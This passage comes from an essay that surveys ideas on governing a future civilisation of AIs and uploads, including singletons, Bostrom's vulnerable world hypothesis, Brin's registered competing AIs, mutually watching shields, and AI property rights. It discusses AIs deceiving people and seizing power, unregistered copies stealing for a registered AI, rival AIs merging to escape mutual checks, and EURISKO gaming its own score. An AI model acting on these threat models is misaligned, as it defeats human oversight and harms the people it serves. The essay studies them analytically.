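Property is especially hard to enforce at the edge of an expanding civilisation. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who settle a star system, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other systems, each of which belongs to whoever lands first. Suppose each system launches a million seeds and two survive on average. Some colonists could launch slightly earlier, with fewer seeds, and move ahead of the others without declining in number. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until an average of only one seed from each system survives, when the frontier is moving as fast as it can without dying out. Colonists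 there who spend resources on art or leisure fall behind.

This result requires colonists with varied or changeable values, colonies free to act on them, and a race long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson acknowledged that other assumptions were reasonable too. Savers who compete at full speed could also stay at his frontier, so his model supports the fear that a race would waste resources more than the fear that eudaemonic minds would disappear. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that which kinds of personality prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

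Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), so it doesn't depend on uploads or starships. He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AIs that replace people, deceive them and gain power. He suggested designing the AIs' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Much of this could begin without a world authority.

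### Selection under a single authority

A singleton that only prevents theft and violence would leave the 466-year calculation unchanged, because the fast lineage never steals or attacks. Michael Wilson made a similar point in 2004, in reply to Bostrom's announcement of his essay on the SL4 list. He wrote that even under a Sysop that stops minds from doing nasty things to each other, meaningful competition would continue unless minds with subjective experience were separated from those without it.

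The singleton would therefore have to interfere with peaceful economic life, though perhaps only slightly. In the example above, a wealth tax of just under 1 per cent a year would cut the fast lineage's growth from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and keep its share from rising. The revenue could pay for the activities that competition discourages. Deciding who owes the tax is harder. An official would have to distinguish a mind that works hard because it loves its work from one that has stopped enjoying anything, and every owner would have a reason to look like the first. Taxpayers would also gain from weakening the authority, and those best at this would grow fastest. Bostrom recognised that a singleton must prevent internal developments from overturning its constitution, possibly by banning the most dangerous types of agent.

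Some groups might be especially good at challenging a single authority. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group. An upload who lets her group delete her when a job is finished costs less than one who wants to retire, and a group of such copies can hold together where ordinary allies would desert. Shulman thought these superorganisms could increase the risk that someone overrides human values but could also help solve global coordination problems. Competition between them might even produce a singleton, which might not care about art or leisure.

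It is also unclear how quickly a power that accepts some inefficiency would lose to its rivals. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and rivals have not eliminated them. But these countries may have survived because technology changes too quickly for any one way of organising society to win. If progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to eliminate less efficient societies.

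### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or an upload who takes over the world.

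A singleton need not have a ruler. Bostrom imagined a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had adopted the code and could check on each other, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. If the code then led the whole society to act together, that society would be a singleton. A world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values would also be one. A machine singleton might be as unobtrusive as Yudkowsky hoped the Sysop would be.

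He listed four things that a good singleton could prevent:

- arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war;
- a wasteful race to colonise space;
- extreme inequality, if one group gets a decisive technology first and keeps the benefits;
- harmful evolutionary paths.

The chief danger of a singleton, as with the Sysop, is that nobody could escape a bad one. When one state adopts a disastrous economic system today, its citizens can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom noted that a bad singleton would remove these remedies, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. An attempt to create one by force could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent, and some versions would add an expensive layer of bureaucracy. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from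 Earth would eventually form a singleton, because societies have grown from bands of hunters to nation states and international institutions.

This broad definition makes it easier to defend the claim that only a singleton can control evolution. If rival powers agreed on a wealth tax and reliably made each other collect it, their agreement could count as a singleton too. The claim then means little more than that coordination problems require coordination, and it gives no special support to a world government or a Sysop.

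Assadi identifies three things that might stop competitive pressure, namely a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a large advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage requires no singleton, since a community that nobody can conquer can live as inefficiently as it likes, though it could still lose the race for unclaimed territory. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are absent, someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the others have failed, should give at least a 2.7 per cent chance to a future that nobody chose, because that is the chance that all three fail. Assadi leaves open how bad that future would be and warns that attempts to prevent it may create other risks.

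### The urn of inventions

The evolutionary danger could take centuries, but a single invention might destroy a civilisation within days. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thought they had avoided a black one by luck.

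He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his scenario, the physicist who discovered the method could not keep it secret for long, because others would discover it too, and governments could not confiscate every piece of glass. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but that would be enough people to destroy hundreds of cities.

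According to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Three features define the semi-anarchic condition:

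- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He describes four types of vulnerability, which differ in who does the harm and why.

| Type | Who does the harm | Example |
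|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few malicious people with easy access to terrible weapons | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states with strong incentives to cause destruction | Weapons that let whichever side strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people who each gain by doing slight damage | Warming of 15 or 20°C from ordinary use of fossil fuels |
| 0 | Careful people who overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the planet into a strange form of matter |

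Stopping all technological development would be extremely harmful and probably impossible. People could try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but if destruction remains easier than defence, this only gains time. Bostrom also considered changing people's motives, but guessed that halving the number of malicious people might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon will require one such person or thousands. He thought a larger reduction would require re-engineering human nature across the world. Minds that can edit themselves might find it technically easy to change their motives, but a single group that refused would still be dangerous.

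That leaves two powers that he thinks would protect against most vulnerabilities. *Preventive policing* would let states stop any individual or small group from carrying out an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* would make states cooperate when their incentives push them towards disaster. Some dangers require only one of these, but a plague that one person could start might require both, because a single state that refused to police its citizens could allow it to start.

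### The freedom tag

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which check them for suspicious behaviour. If the computers detect any, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them. Software and other people also monitor the officers.

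Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global output. It might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But its mistakes could do much more harm than the expense. If one person in a million were planning mass destruction, there would be about 7,700 plotters in the population of 2019. If the computers wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten thousand, they would flag about 770,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expected that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning innocent people in that proportion.

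He does not propose that governments introduce the tags now. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall judgement on surveillance or world government. He warns that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions and majorities enforce conformity, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try a better system. Building the equipment in advance and leaving it switched off would not remove the danger, since someone might later switch it on for another purpose. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate.

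He argues for preparing early mainly because there may be no time later. Someone could publish a deadly recipe online and leave governments only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement may take even longer. The superpowers knew during the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

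This argument supports much narrower powers than those needed to control evolution. Bostrom asks for the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to solve the few international problems that could end in devastation. Nearly everyone would agree to stop a person from releasing a plague, but few would as readily let an authority tax a law-abiding neighbour because she works too much and enjoys too little. A person could therefore accept a global authority that prevents plagues without accepting one that decides how posthumans should live.

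Critics have questioned whether even the narrower powers are necessary. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the dangers of relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argued, like the Foresight Institute, that the danger of an invention depends partly on what people have already built. Long-range missiles, for example, are less dangerous if an effective shield exists first. Societies may therefore be able to protect themselves by developing defences before weapons, without watching everyone. But Nielsen also thought that some easily made weapons might be nearly impossible to defend against in any circumstances. He considered self-replicating nanomachines a plausible case and saw little protection against them except preventing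 their development.

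## Many powerful agents that check one another

Bostrom accepted that nobody could escape a bad singleton, but he thought people might need a singleton anyway. David Brin sees the impossibility of escape as a reason never to build one. In his 2023 *Wired* essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that the only method that has ever curbed thieves, kings and feudal lords is making them answer to rivals.

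Modern societies have rivals check one another in what Brin calls arenas: markets, science, democracy, courts and sports. A prosecutor who hides evidence faces a defence lawyer whose job is to find it, and a scientist who fakes a result has competitors eager to expose him. Each arena has rules meant to limit cheating. Brin admits that the method has never worked perfectly and that cheaters always threaten it.

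Brin thinks most people imagine powerful AI in one of three forms, each resembling an old kind of bad government. If a few companies and states own all the AIs, the result is like feudalism. AIs that copy themselves throughout the internet would bring chaos, and a single all-powerful AI would be a despot. Brin instead proposes separate AIs of roughly equal strength that compete with one another and report one another's abuses. He argues that humans will soon be too slow to follow what such minds do, but other AIs will be able to keep up. Nobody would have to define every kind of bad behaviour in advance, because the rival AIs would keep finding new kinds.

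The arenas in his historical examples succeeded among human beings, who are roughly equal in natural strength, and in countries where police could enforce a court's verdict. These examples show that rivalry can restrain the powerful under those conditions, but among posthumans somebody would have to create the conditions as well as the arenas.

### Names, homes and reputations

Rivals cannot punish an agent they cannot identify. If a program commits a fraud, copies itself to forty computers and deletes the original, it is hard to say whom to accuse. Brin proposes *individuation*, or giving each AI a separate and lasting identity.

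Under Brin's proposal, every AI above a certain level of ability would have a "true name", a phrase he takes from Vinge. A registration code alone would be too easy to forge, and future AIs may find flaws in blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly), even though these look secure today. Brin would therefore tie each identity to a physical place. The AI would keep what he calls a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of computer memory, even if it did most of its work elsewhere. The kernel would work like a driving licence. A customer or rival could query that address to confirm that the program it was dealing with belonged to a known individual. A weaker program without a kernel would need a stronger AI to vouch for it.

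The identity consultant Guy Huntington, whose work Brin discusses, expects a major institution to run such a register. Brin doubts that regulation would be enough, because legislatures are slow and some countries would opt out. He relies more on people, companies and AIs refusing to do business with anything that failed the check. An AI could lose its kernel if it lost a lawsuit or if the computer's owner disowned it. It would then become an outlaw unless it found another trusted host or offered a revised version of itself that seemed more reliable. AIs that exposed wrongdoing would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

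Refusing to trade should work well against AIs with no registered identity, since they could cheat you and vanish. It works less well against a registered AI that has cheated somebody else, because you may still profit from dealing with it. It also deters only AIs that need to trade. A boycott would badly hurt an AI that buys nine-tenths of its electricity and chips from others, but it might barely affect one with its own power station and chip factory.

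A registered AI could also keep a clean record under its public identity while an unregistered copy stole for it. Rivals would have to catch the copy and trace it to the registered AI. Brin particularly wants AIs to have incentives to denounce anything that refuses to identify itself, and his proposal needs those incentives to deal with such copies.

### Keeping the rivals equal and separate

The rewards could destroy the equality that the scheme depends on. Suppose a hundred AIs start out equal, and each successful report gives the reporter a tenth more computing power. An AI that made 25 successful reports would have almost eleven times the computing power it started with, which would probably make it better at detecting the next offence. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin suggests that AIs that grow and behave well could be allowed to reproduce by splitting into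 smaller ones, though he calls this part tricky. The AI in our example would become about eleven AIs of the original size, but they might go on acting as one if they all kept its goals.

Brin raised a similar worry in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thought AIs would easily understand separation into independent units, since they could do it whenever they wished, but might find it harder to keep the units separate and sincerely competing. Two rival AIs could perhaps merge their minds, which two opposing lawyers cannot do, and they would be most tempted to merge when competing used up a lot of their resources. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin had asked for a diversity of types, designs and minds. This might help, because AIs built in very different ways would probably find it harder to merge and would be less likely to share a flaw.

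Brin hopes that the AIs will choose to stay separate because they see the advantages. In his view, open and competitive societies have created more wealth and knowledge than all the hierarchies in history combined. He also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. If most civilisations stagnated under a single rigid power, AIs might take their absence as a reason to try something else. But this argument appeals most to minds that care more about creativity than about their own security. The AI closest to dominating the others would also have the most to give up, and Brin concedes that diversity is an inconvenience "if you are already one of the monoliths".

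Brin repeated the central claim in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026), and in March 2026 he published a book on the subject, *AIlien Minds*. His proposal may have become stricter. In 2023 he wanted kernels only for the more capable AIs and expected refusal to spread faster than any law. He now wants to use "white hat" AIs against predatory ones and to mandate a unique digital licence for every AI agent, according to the summary of a March 2026 interview, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), and such a mandate would require an authority that can impose it.

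### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Mark S. Miller, who coined "nanarchy", helped develop a more technical version of the case for many powers. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) argue that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment from an earlier essay by Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, in which a box receives problems and rewards through a window. If the box holds only algae and fish, it will solve very few problems. It will solve many more with a person inside, and vastly more again with an industrial civilisation inside. If intelligence is the ability to solve such problems, civilisation has more of it than any person, and new AIs can join it as further parts.

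The authors think civilisation is safer because it has no overall goal. People usually trade because both sides expect to gain, so voluntary dealings tend to make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a *Pareto-preferred* change. Over thousands of years, laws and customs have made such dealings easier, so civilisation moves, imperfectly, towards what its members want. This decentralised approach doesn't require philosophers to agree on what is good for humanity, whereas Yudkowsky's requires someone to work that out before the first superintelligence arrives.

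They add that people who can give a powerful AI the right goals should also be able to stop it from seizing power. They could then release many copies of the new technology to serve different owners. This doesn't follow if good goals are the designers' only way to restrain an AI. The designers might know how to give one AI good goals but have no way to restrain a thousand AIs whose owners want different things.

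The authors also point out that states and large companies are already superintelligences by their definition, and that civilisation has survived them. The American founders faced a similar problem when they designed a government much more powerful than any citizen. They set its branches against one another to avoid tyranny, without trying to make the government ideal. This made it slower, which the authors consider a worthwhile trade-off. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because governments and companies are still made up largely of people, who think at human speed and can refuse an order.

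Peterson, Miller and Duettmann developed these ideas in their book *Gaming the Future* (2022), and Duettmann (2024) later posted a simplified version. One chapter, *Welcome New Players*, states that the general expectation that everyone will deal voluntarily can collapse if one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. An AI with 1 per cent of all resources needs the other 99 per cent and the rules that let it trade with them, whereas one with 45 per cent may see less reason to trade for what it wants.

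Humans also need something to offer. The 2017 paper predicts that human labour will lose nearly all its value once machines do everything better, while the owners of capital grow extremely rich. It therefore supports Drexler's *Inheritance Day*, on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Like Yudkowsky's division of the Solar System, this would happen only once. The paper proposes keeping most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because nobody yet has experience managing such property.

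### Secure computers and mutual watchers

Voluntary exchange breaks down if one side can simply take what it wants. In software, the proposal is meant to prevent this through *capability-based security*, which computer scientists have known about since the 1960s. Each program holds an unforgeable permission for every resource it may use and has no way to reach anything else. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a full-scale attack by expert testers. Such a proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, so it could protect a weak mind from a much stronger one.

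But the proof assumes that the chip works as its designers described. A manufacturer could build in a backdoor, perhaps on a government's orders. Chips with open designs and randomised layouts would make this very hard, but they would run at least ten times slower, and the authors think that even a 3 per cent overhead puts most buyers off. They expect companies to respond to a major attack with more of the familiar methods that already fail.

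They have more hope for blockchains, where insecure programs lose money quickly and disappear. But thieves found a bug in the DAO, an investment program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's members then adopted a new version of the ledger in which the theft had never happened. The paper calls this a terrible precedent, because the rules were supposed to be whatever the code said. The reversal also shows that the participants wanted a judge as soon as the automatic rules gave a result they could not accept.

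Another chapter of the book, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes an *active shield* against physical weapons, Drexler's term for a network of sensors and machines that detects attacks and stops them. The shield would be "mutually suspicious". Many parties would own parts of it, each part would watch the others, and if one misused its weapons, the rest would combine to shut it down. The sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only when there were signs of danger that everyone had agreed on in advance. A sniffer dog similarly signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

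The authors disagree with Brin's suggestion that people should answer surveillance by watching the watchers. They argue that this would destroy privacy and give the most power to whoever was best at analysing the recordings. A weakness of their own design is that other watchers can see a machine attack someone but cannot easily see it leak a secret.

The most dangerous moment may come before the shield exists. Whoever can build a restrained shield can also build one without restraints, so each side has a reason to strike before its rivals finish. The authors want everyone to switch on their parts of the shield at the same time, but admit that they have no simple answer if someone moves early. They also have a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. The 2017 paper says the finished system would hold "an effective monopoly of force". It would probably be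 a singleton by Bostrom's definition, although no single owner would control it.

### Sharing a law with stronger minds

Robin Hanson gives a different reason to expect that humans could live safely among stronger minds. In *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 blog post, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would care much more about low prices, people you liked and protection from thieves than about how the inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks humans will eventually be like retirees in a world run by robots, living on savings because they have few skills to sell. In his view, they will be safe if the robots respect property, and the robots will need property law anyway to keep the peace among themselves.

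In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep peace between people who have very little in common. These arrangements depend on making commitments and checking that others keep them, with hardly any need for sympathy. He recommends that humans and AIs live together and use the same institutions, with as few legal distinctions between them as possible.

Guive Assadi explains why stronger AIs might leave human property alone in *The case for AI property rights*. Once owners start robbing one group, each of them may fear being next. How strongly this fear deters robbery depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of everything, and the AIs could take it without a fight and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI would become about 1 per cent richer, but it would be worse off on average if the robbery raised its own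 risk of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. If humans owned 20 per cent, each AI would gain on average unless the robbery raised that risk by 20 points or more. Inheritance Day would therefore give humans more to live on, but also give the AIs more reason to rob them.

The outcome depends on whether robbing humans would frighten the AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, points out that human societies give animals only the legal protection that human values happen to support. Farmers who take from animals do not fear for their own farms. AIs might draw an equally clear line between themselves and humans, and robbing humans would then add almost no risk for the AIs. Hanson's advice to mix the two groups and treat them alike in law makes sense as a way to blur that line. It works best if some AIs resemble humans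 in strength or in how they earn a living, because those AIs would have good reason to worry about being robbed next.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal models to argue that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by destroying or permanently disempowering it, even though the conflict would do great harm. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs who came to rely on the property system would not want to undermine it. Both proposals rely on law, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* observes that legal protection lasts only while a majority, counted by power, remains committed to enforcing it. AIs may share this commitment if it comes from the nature of institutions, but it may instead come from human traits such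 as empathy and conformity, which AIs may lack.

### A theft among equals

All of these proposals rely on rivals to punish wrongdoing. Suppose a hundred registered AIs each own 100 units of computing power. One steals 10 units from another, and a third reports the theft.

The other 97 saw nothing. The thief says that the victim forged its records and that the witness is lying to earn the reward. This is possible, since any reward for accusations will attract false ones. If checking the evidence takes one unit and each of the 97 checks for itself, they use 97 units to settle a theft of 10. They could save 96 by appointing a single judge. But the thief would then gain by bribing the judge with anything less than 10 units for an acquittal, so somebody would have to watch the judge.

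Now suppose the judge finds the thief guilty and it refuses to hand over the 10 units. Taking them by force would use up 20 units in damage and effort, so the victim won't do it alone. Punishing the thief would also deter other thieves, which might be worth half a unit to each of the 99 other AIs, or about 50 units altogether. They should clearly act, and if they all contributed equally, each would give up only about a fifth of a unit. But any AI that acted alone would lose 20 units for a benefit of half a unit, and each would do best if the others contributed and it didn't. If fewer than forty contribute, each contributor gives up more than the deterrence is worth to it.

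Brin's boycott avoids fighting, but an AI can still lose more by punishing the thief than it gains. If it earns one unit a year by trading with the thief, it gives up that unit by joining a boycott and gains the same half unit from deterrence. It will probably keep trading unless it expects to be the next victim.

The AIs could let whoever caught the thief collect the 20 units from it as well. Volunteers would then come forward, but they would profit from convicting the innocent, so they could not also be the judges. Alternatively, each AI could leave a deposit of 30 units with its host, the owner of the computer that holds its kernel. The judge would order the host to pay the victim, and nobody would have to fight. The hosts would hold 3,000 of the 10,000 units and could switch off anyone's kernel, so they would in effect be the police. Spreading the deposits among many hosts would make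 each one less dangerous, but the others would still need some way to deal with a host that ignored the judge.

### Politics as the referee

Brin declined in *Wired* to define the "courtroom or cop procedures for cybernetic immortals". In July 2023, a reader of his blog objected that competition among AIs could become an arms race, and that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed completely, and answered that politics is how people compete to find policies they can then establish together. Rival football clubs likewise run a league together, because none of them can play without one.

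In January 2026 he wrote that "some entity has to create the regulations", since every competitive system quickly fails without them. He imagined that the AIs might create just enough of an "overmind" to supervise their competition and otherwise leave them alone. His novel *Earth* had depicted a loose, light-handed planetary mind of this kind. He noted that the Chinese Communist Party also believes in a small group at the top that oversees competition below. He thinks its version is too hierarchical but does not consider the matter settled.

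Politics is better suited to making rules than to enforcing them. The hundred AIs could vote for a fine of 30 units, but someone would still have to collect it. They would also have to know who may vote. Brin points out that democracy cannot work for beings that divide and copy themselves without limit, and he hopes to solve this by keeping the number of individuals small. But agreeing on a number would do little unless someone could already stop an AI from making more copies on any computer it has.

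Brin's reply also brings his position closer to a single authority than his language about monoliths suggests. The main difference is the referee's strength. A Sysop would be stronger than everyone else combined, so nobody could remove it, whereas Brin's referee would have to be weaker than the players combined so that they could replace it if it cheated. Suppose it controls 10 per cent of all force and a hundred equal players share the rest. It can overpower any eleven of them, but twelve acting together can defy it unless enough of the other 88 take its side.

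## An evolving ecology without an overseer

The rivals in Brin's proposal need a referee that they can still overpower. Sandberg suggested that posthumans might manage without one. When Atkins asked what could be stable besides a Sysop or total death, Sandberg replied, "Stable states are dead states." He preferred an "eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which countermeasures emerge along with disasters.

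The two men meant different things by "stable". Atkins answered that only his bottom layer had to be stable, and that it would stop people from sliding towards extinction unless everyone suddenly decided to. Sandberg doubted that anyone could provide such a layer without limiting growth, because he expected that the overseer would have to be about as complex as the society it watched.

A balance of power also has no overseer, but its members must keep any one of them from becoming dominant. If ten powers each hold a tenth of all resources and one grows to 30 per cent, the others should arm themselves or combine against it, because at 60 per cent it may be too late. In an ecology, nobody is responsible for watching for such growth. The growing power may collapse by itself, or it may attract thieves and parasites that specialise in exploiting it, much as a disease spreads fastest through fields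 planted with a single crop. An ecology can therefore survive upheavals that would end a balance of power. But if the power at 60 per cent uses its lead to stop everyone else from adapting, the ecology ends, and nothing in Sandberg's sketch ensures that a countermeasure arrives before then.

### Sandpiles and the size of disasters

Sandberg took the phrase "self-organised critical" from physics. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987), using a computer model of a sandpile. In the usual version, the computer drops grains of sand one at a time onto random squares of a grid. When a square has four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours. If the square is at the edge, any grain without a neighbouring square to land on falls off the grid. Any neighbour that now has four grains topples too, and this continues until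 every square has three or fewer.

On a three-by-three grid with three grains on every square, adding one grain to the middle sets off ten topplings and throws 12 of the 28 grains off the table. If the middle square had held only two grains, the added grain would have stayed where it fell. The size of the avalanche depends on the state of the pile, so nobody could predict it from the falling grain alone.

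A large grid that starts empty fills until it holds slightly more than two grains per square on average. After that, sand falls off the edges as fast as it arrives. Most new grains cause little or no movement, but some set off avalanches that cross the whole grid. Physicists call a system *critical* when a small disturbance can have effects of any size, up to the size of the system itself. Most systems are critical only if someone sets the temperature or some other quantity very precisely, but the sandpile reaches this state by itself and stays near it. It is an attractive model for a society with no overseer because it never settles down and nobody has to maintain it.

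Large avalanches are the main danger. Suppose that in a society of a million minds, a disaster ten times larger is ten times rarer. Of a thousand disasters that each kill at least a thousand minds, about a hundred will kill at least ten thousand, ten will kill at least a hundred thousand, and one will kill all million. If these disasters happen once a year and the population recovers after the smaller ones, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is about 63 per cent. In the standard sandpile model, large avalanches are even more common than this rule implies.

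Sandberg's society is also supposed to keep growing, which might make it safer. If the population doubles every century while disasters stay as frequent and as large as before, disasters large enough to kill everyone become rarer, and the chance that one ever happens is about 13 per cent. But more minds can also start more disasters. If the number of disasters grows in proportion to the population, the risk of extinction stays at about one in a thousand every year, and the society has almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years. Sandpiles resemble the second case, since a larger table allows larger avalanches.

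Countermeasures might make large disasters rarer than the rule predicts, since people learn from the disasters they survive. But they learn most about small, frequent disasters, and they can't learn from one that kills everyone. Preventing small disasters can also lead to larger ones. When foresters put out every small fire, dead wood accumulates, and the fire they eventually fail to stop is much larger. A steady series of small failures may similarly keep a society from building up to a huge one, which is probably the best reason to accept some disasters.

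Nobody has shown that a posthuman society would behave like a sandpile, and even real piles of grain often don't. *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (Vidar Frette and colleagues, 1996) reported avalanches of all sizes in piles of long-grained rice but not in piles of rounder rice. If the shape of a grain can make this much difference, minds that can foresee an avalanche and avoid it may behave very differently again. Sandberg called his sketch "complex, messy and hard to analyse in detail", and thought this put it at an unfair disadvantage against proposals that people can state in a sentence.

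### Variety and stability

An ecology also depends on variety, so that whatever kills one kind of mind may leave others alive. But Robert May showed in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972) that having more species, and more links among them, does not necessarily make a community more stable, contrary to what many ecologists had believed.

May considered a community of *S* species whose numbers are in equilibrium. Left alone, each species returns to its usual numbers after a small disturbance, at a rate that he set to 1. Each species also has a chance *C* of affecting any other, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. May found that a large community almost certainly returns to equilibrium if

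σ√(*SC*) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1.

If there are 100 kinds of posthuman mind, each with a 10 per cent chance of affecting any other kind, and σ is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × √10, or about 0.79, so the community is stable. With 200 kinds, it is about 1.12, so a small disturbance will grow. The threshold is 160 kinds.

Real species do not affect one another at random. If lions do well because of gazelles, gazelles do badly because of lions. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how the limit changes when the two effects in each pair are related. With the figures above, and strengths that follow a bell curve, their formulas give these results:

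| How two linked kinds affect each other | Largest stable number of kinds |
|---|---|
| At random | 160 |
| One gains and the other loses, as when one eats the other | about 1,200 |
| Both gain or both lose | about 60 |

In this model, a community of predators and prey is far more stable than one whose members help each other. Helpers amplify each other's gains and losses, whereas a predator that becomes too numerous runs out of prey.

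May's condition shows that adding new kinds of mind doesn't automatically make a society safer. It doesn't reliably predict exactly when a society of designed agents would become unstable, because they can choose their own links. If 200 kinds of mind reduced the chance of a link between any two of them from 10 to 7 per cent, their society would be stable again. But a mind that gives up a profitable link bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit, the same problem that kept the hundred AIs from punishing a thief.

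Sandberg might not mind if his society failed May's condition. An unstable community can cycle or move to a different equilibrium instead of collapsing, and he did not want an equilibrium anyway. May's equations also track only how many members each species has, which is a more important limitation for anyone who wants to protect individuals. A community can comfortably meet the condition even if every animal in it is eventually eaten by another.

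### Ecosystems with and without force

The rules of an ecology largely determine whether its members eat one another or trade. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) defined an ecosystem as any set of evolving entities that interact within a framework of rules, and looked for the strategies that win under different rules. The essay also introduced the box of algae and fish.

In nature an animal can get food by force, so predators and prey invest in what the authors call "teeth and armor". Even plants waste energy this way. Trees build huge trunks to take light from their neighbours, whereas cooperating plants could cover the ground as moss or grass and store the energy as sugar. In an idealised market nobody can take anything by force, so everyone has to offer something in exchange, and the winning strategy is to be "productive and wary".

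The essay uses a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod to show how good behaviour can evolve without a ruler. In each match, two programs play about 200 rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets five points and the other gets none. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

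Miller and Drexler simulated what happens when successful programs multiply. "Con men", which always cheat, flourished at first by exploiting "suckers", which always cooperate. As the suckers became rare, the con men lost their advantage, and Tit for Tat drove them to extinction. A countermeasure emerged with nobody in charge, as Sandberg hoped, but only after many of the suckers had been eliminated.

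It also needed many rounds. Over 200 rounds, a con man gets 204 points against Tit for Tat, while two Tit for Tat players earn 600 each. In a single round, the con man gets five points and Tit for Tat gets none. If the first betrayal among posthumans is fatal, the victim has no second round in which to retaliate.

Miller and Drexler recommend a software market that removes this danger through *encapsulation*, which, like capability-based security, keeps each program from taking what belongs to another. Theft would be as impossible for programs as faster-than-light travel is for humans. This ecology has no ruler, but it starts from a law that its members cannot break, however they evolve. In that respect it is closer to Atkins's bottom layer than to Sandberg's sketch.

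Parasites can still arise under peaceful rules. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, contained rules of thumb that created and judged one another. One reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others judged interesting. Miller and Drexler proposed making programs pay for computing time with money they could not create, so that a group that produced nothing useful would go broke. They admitted that fraud, monopolies, economic slumps and free-riding would remain.

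They wanted to get useful work out of software, and they could accept bankruptcy because the participants in their market "are not people" and going broke doesn't hurt them. Uploads would be people, and bankruptcy would kill an upload if it meant losing the memory the upload ran in.

### Moravec's competing descendants

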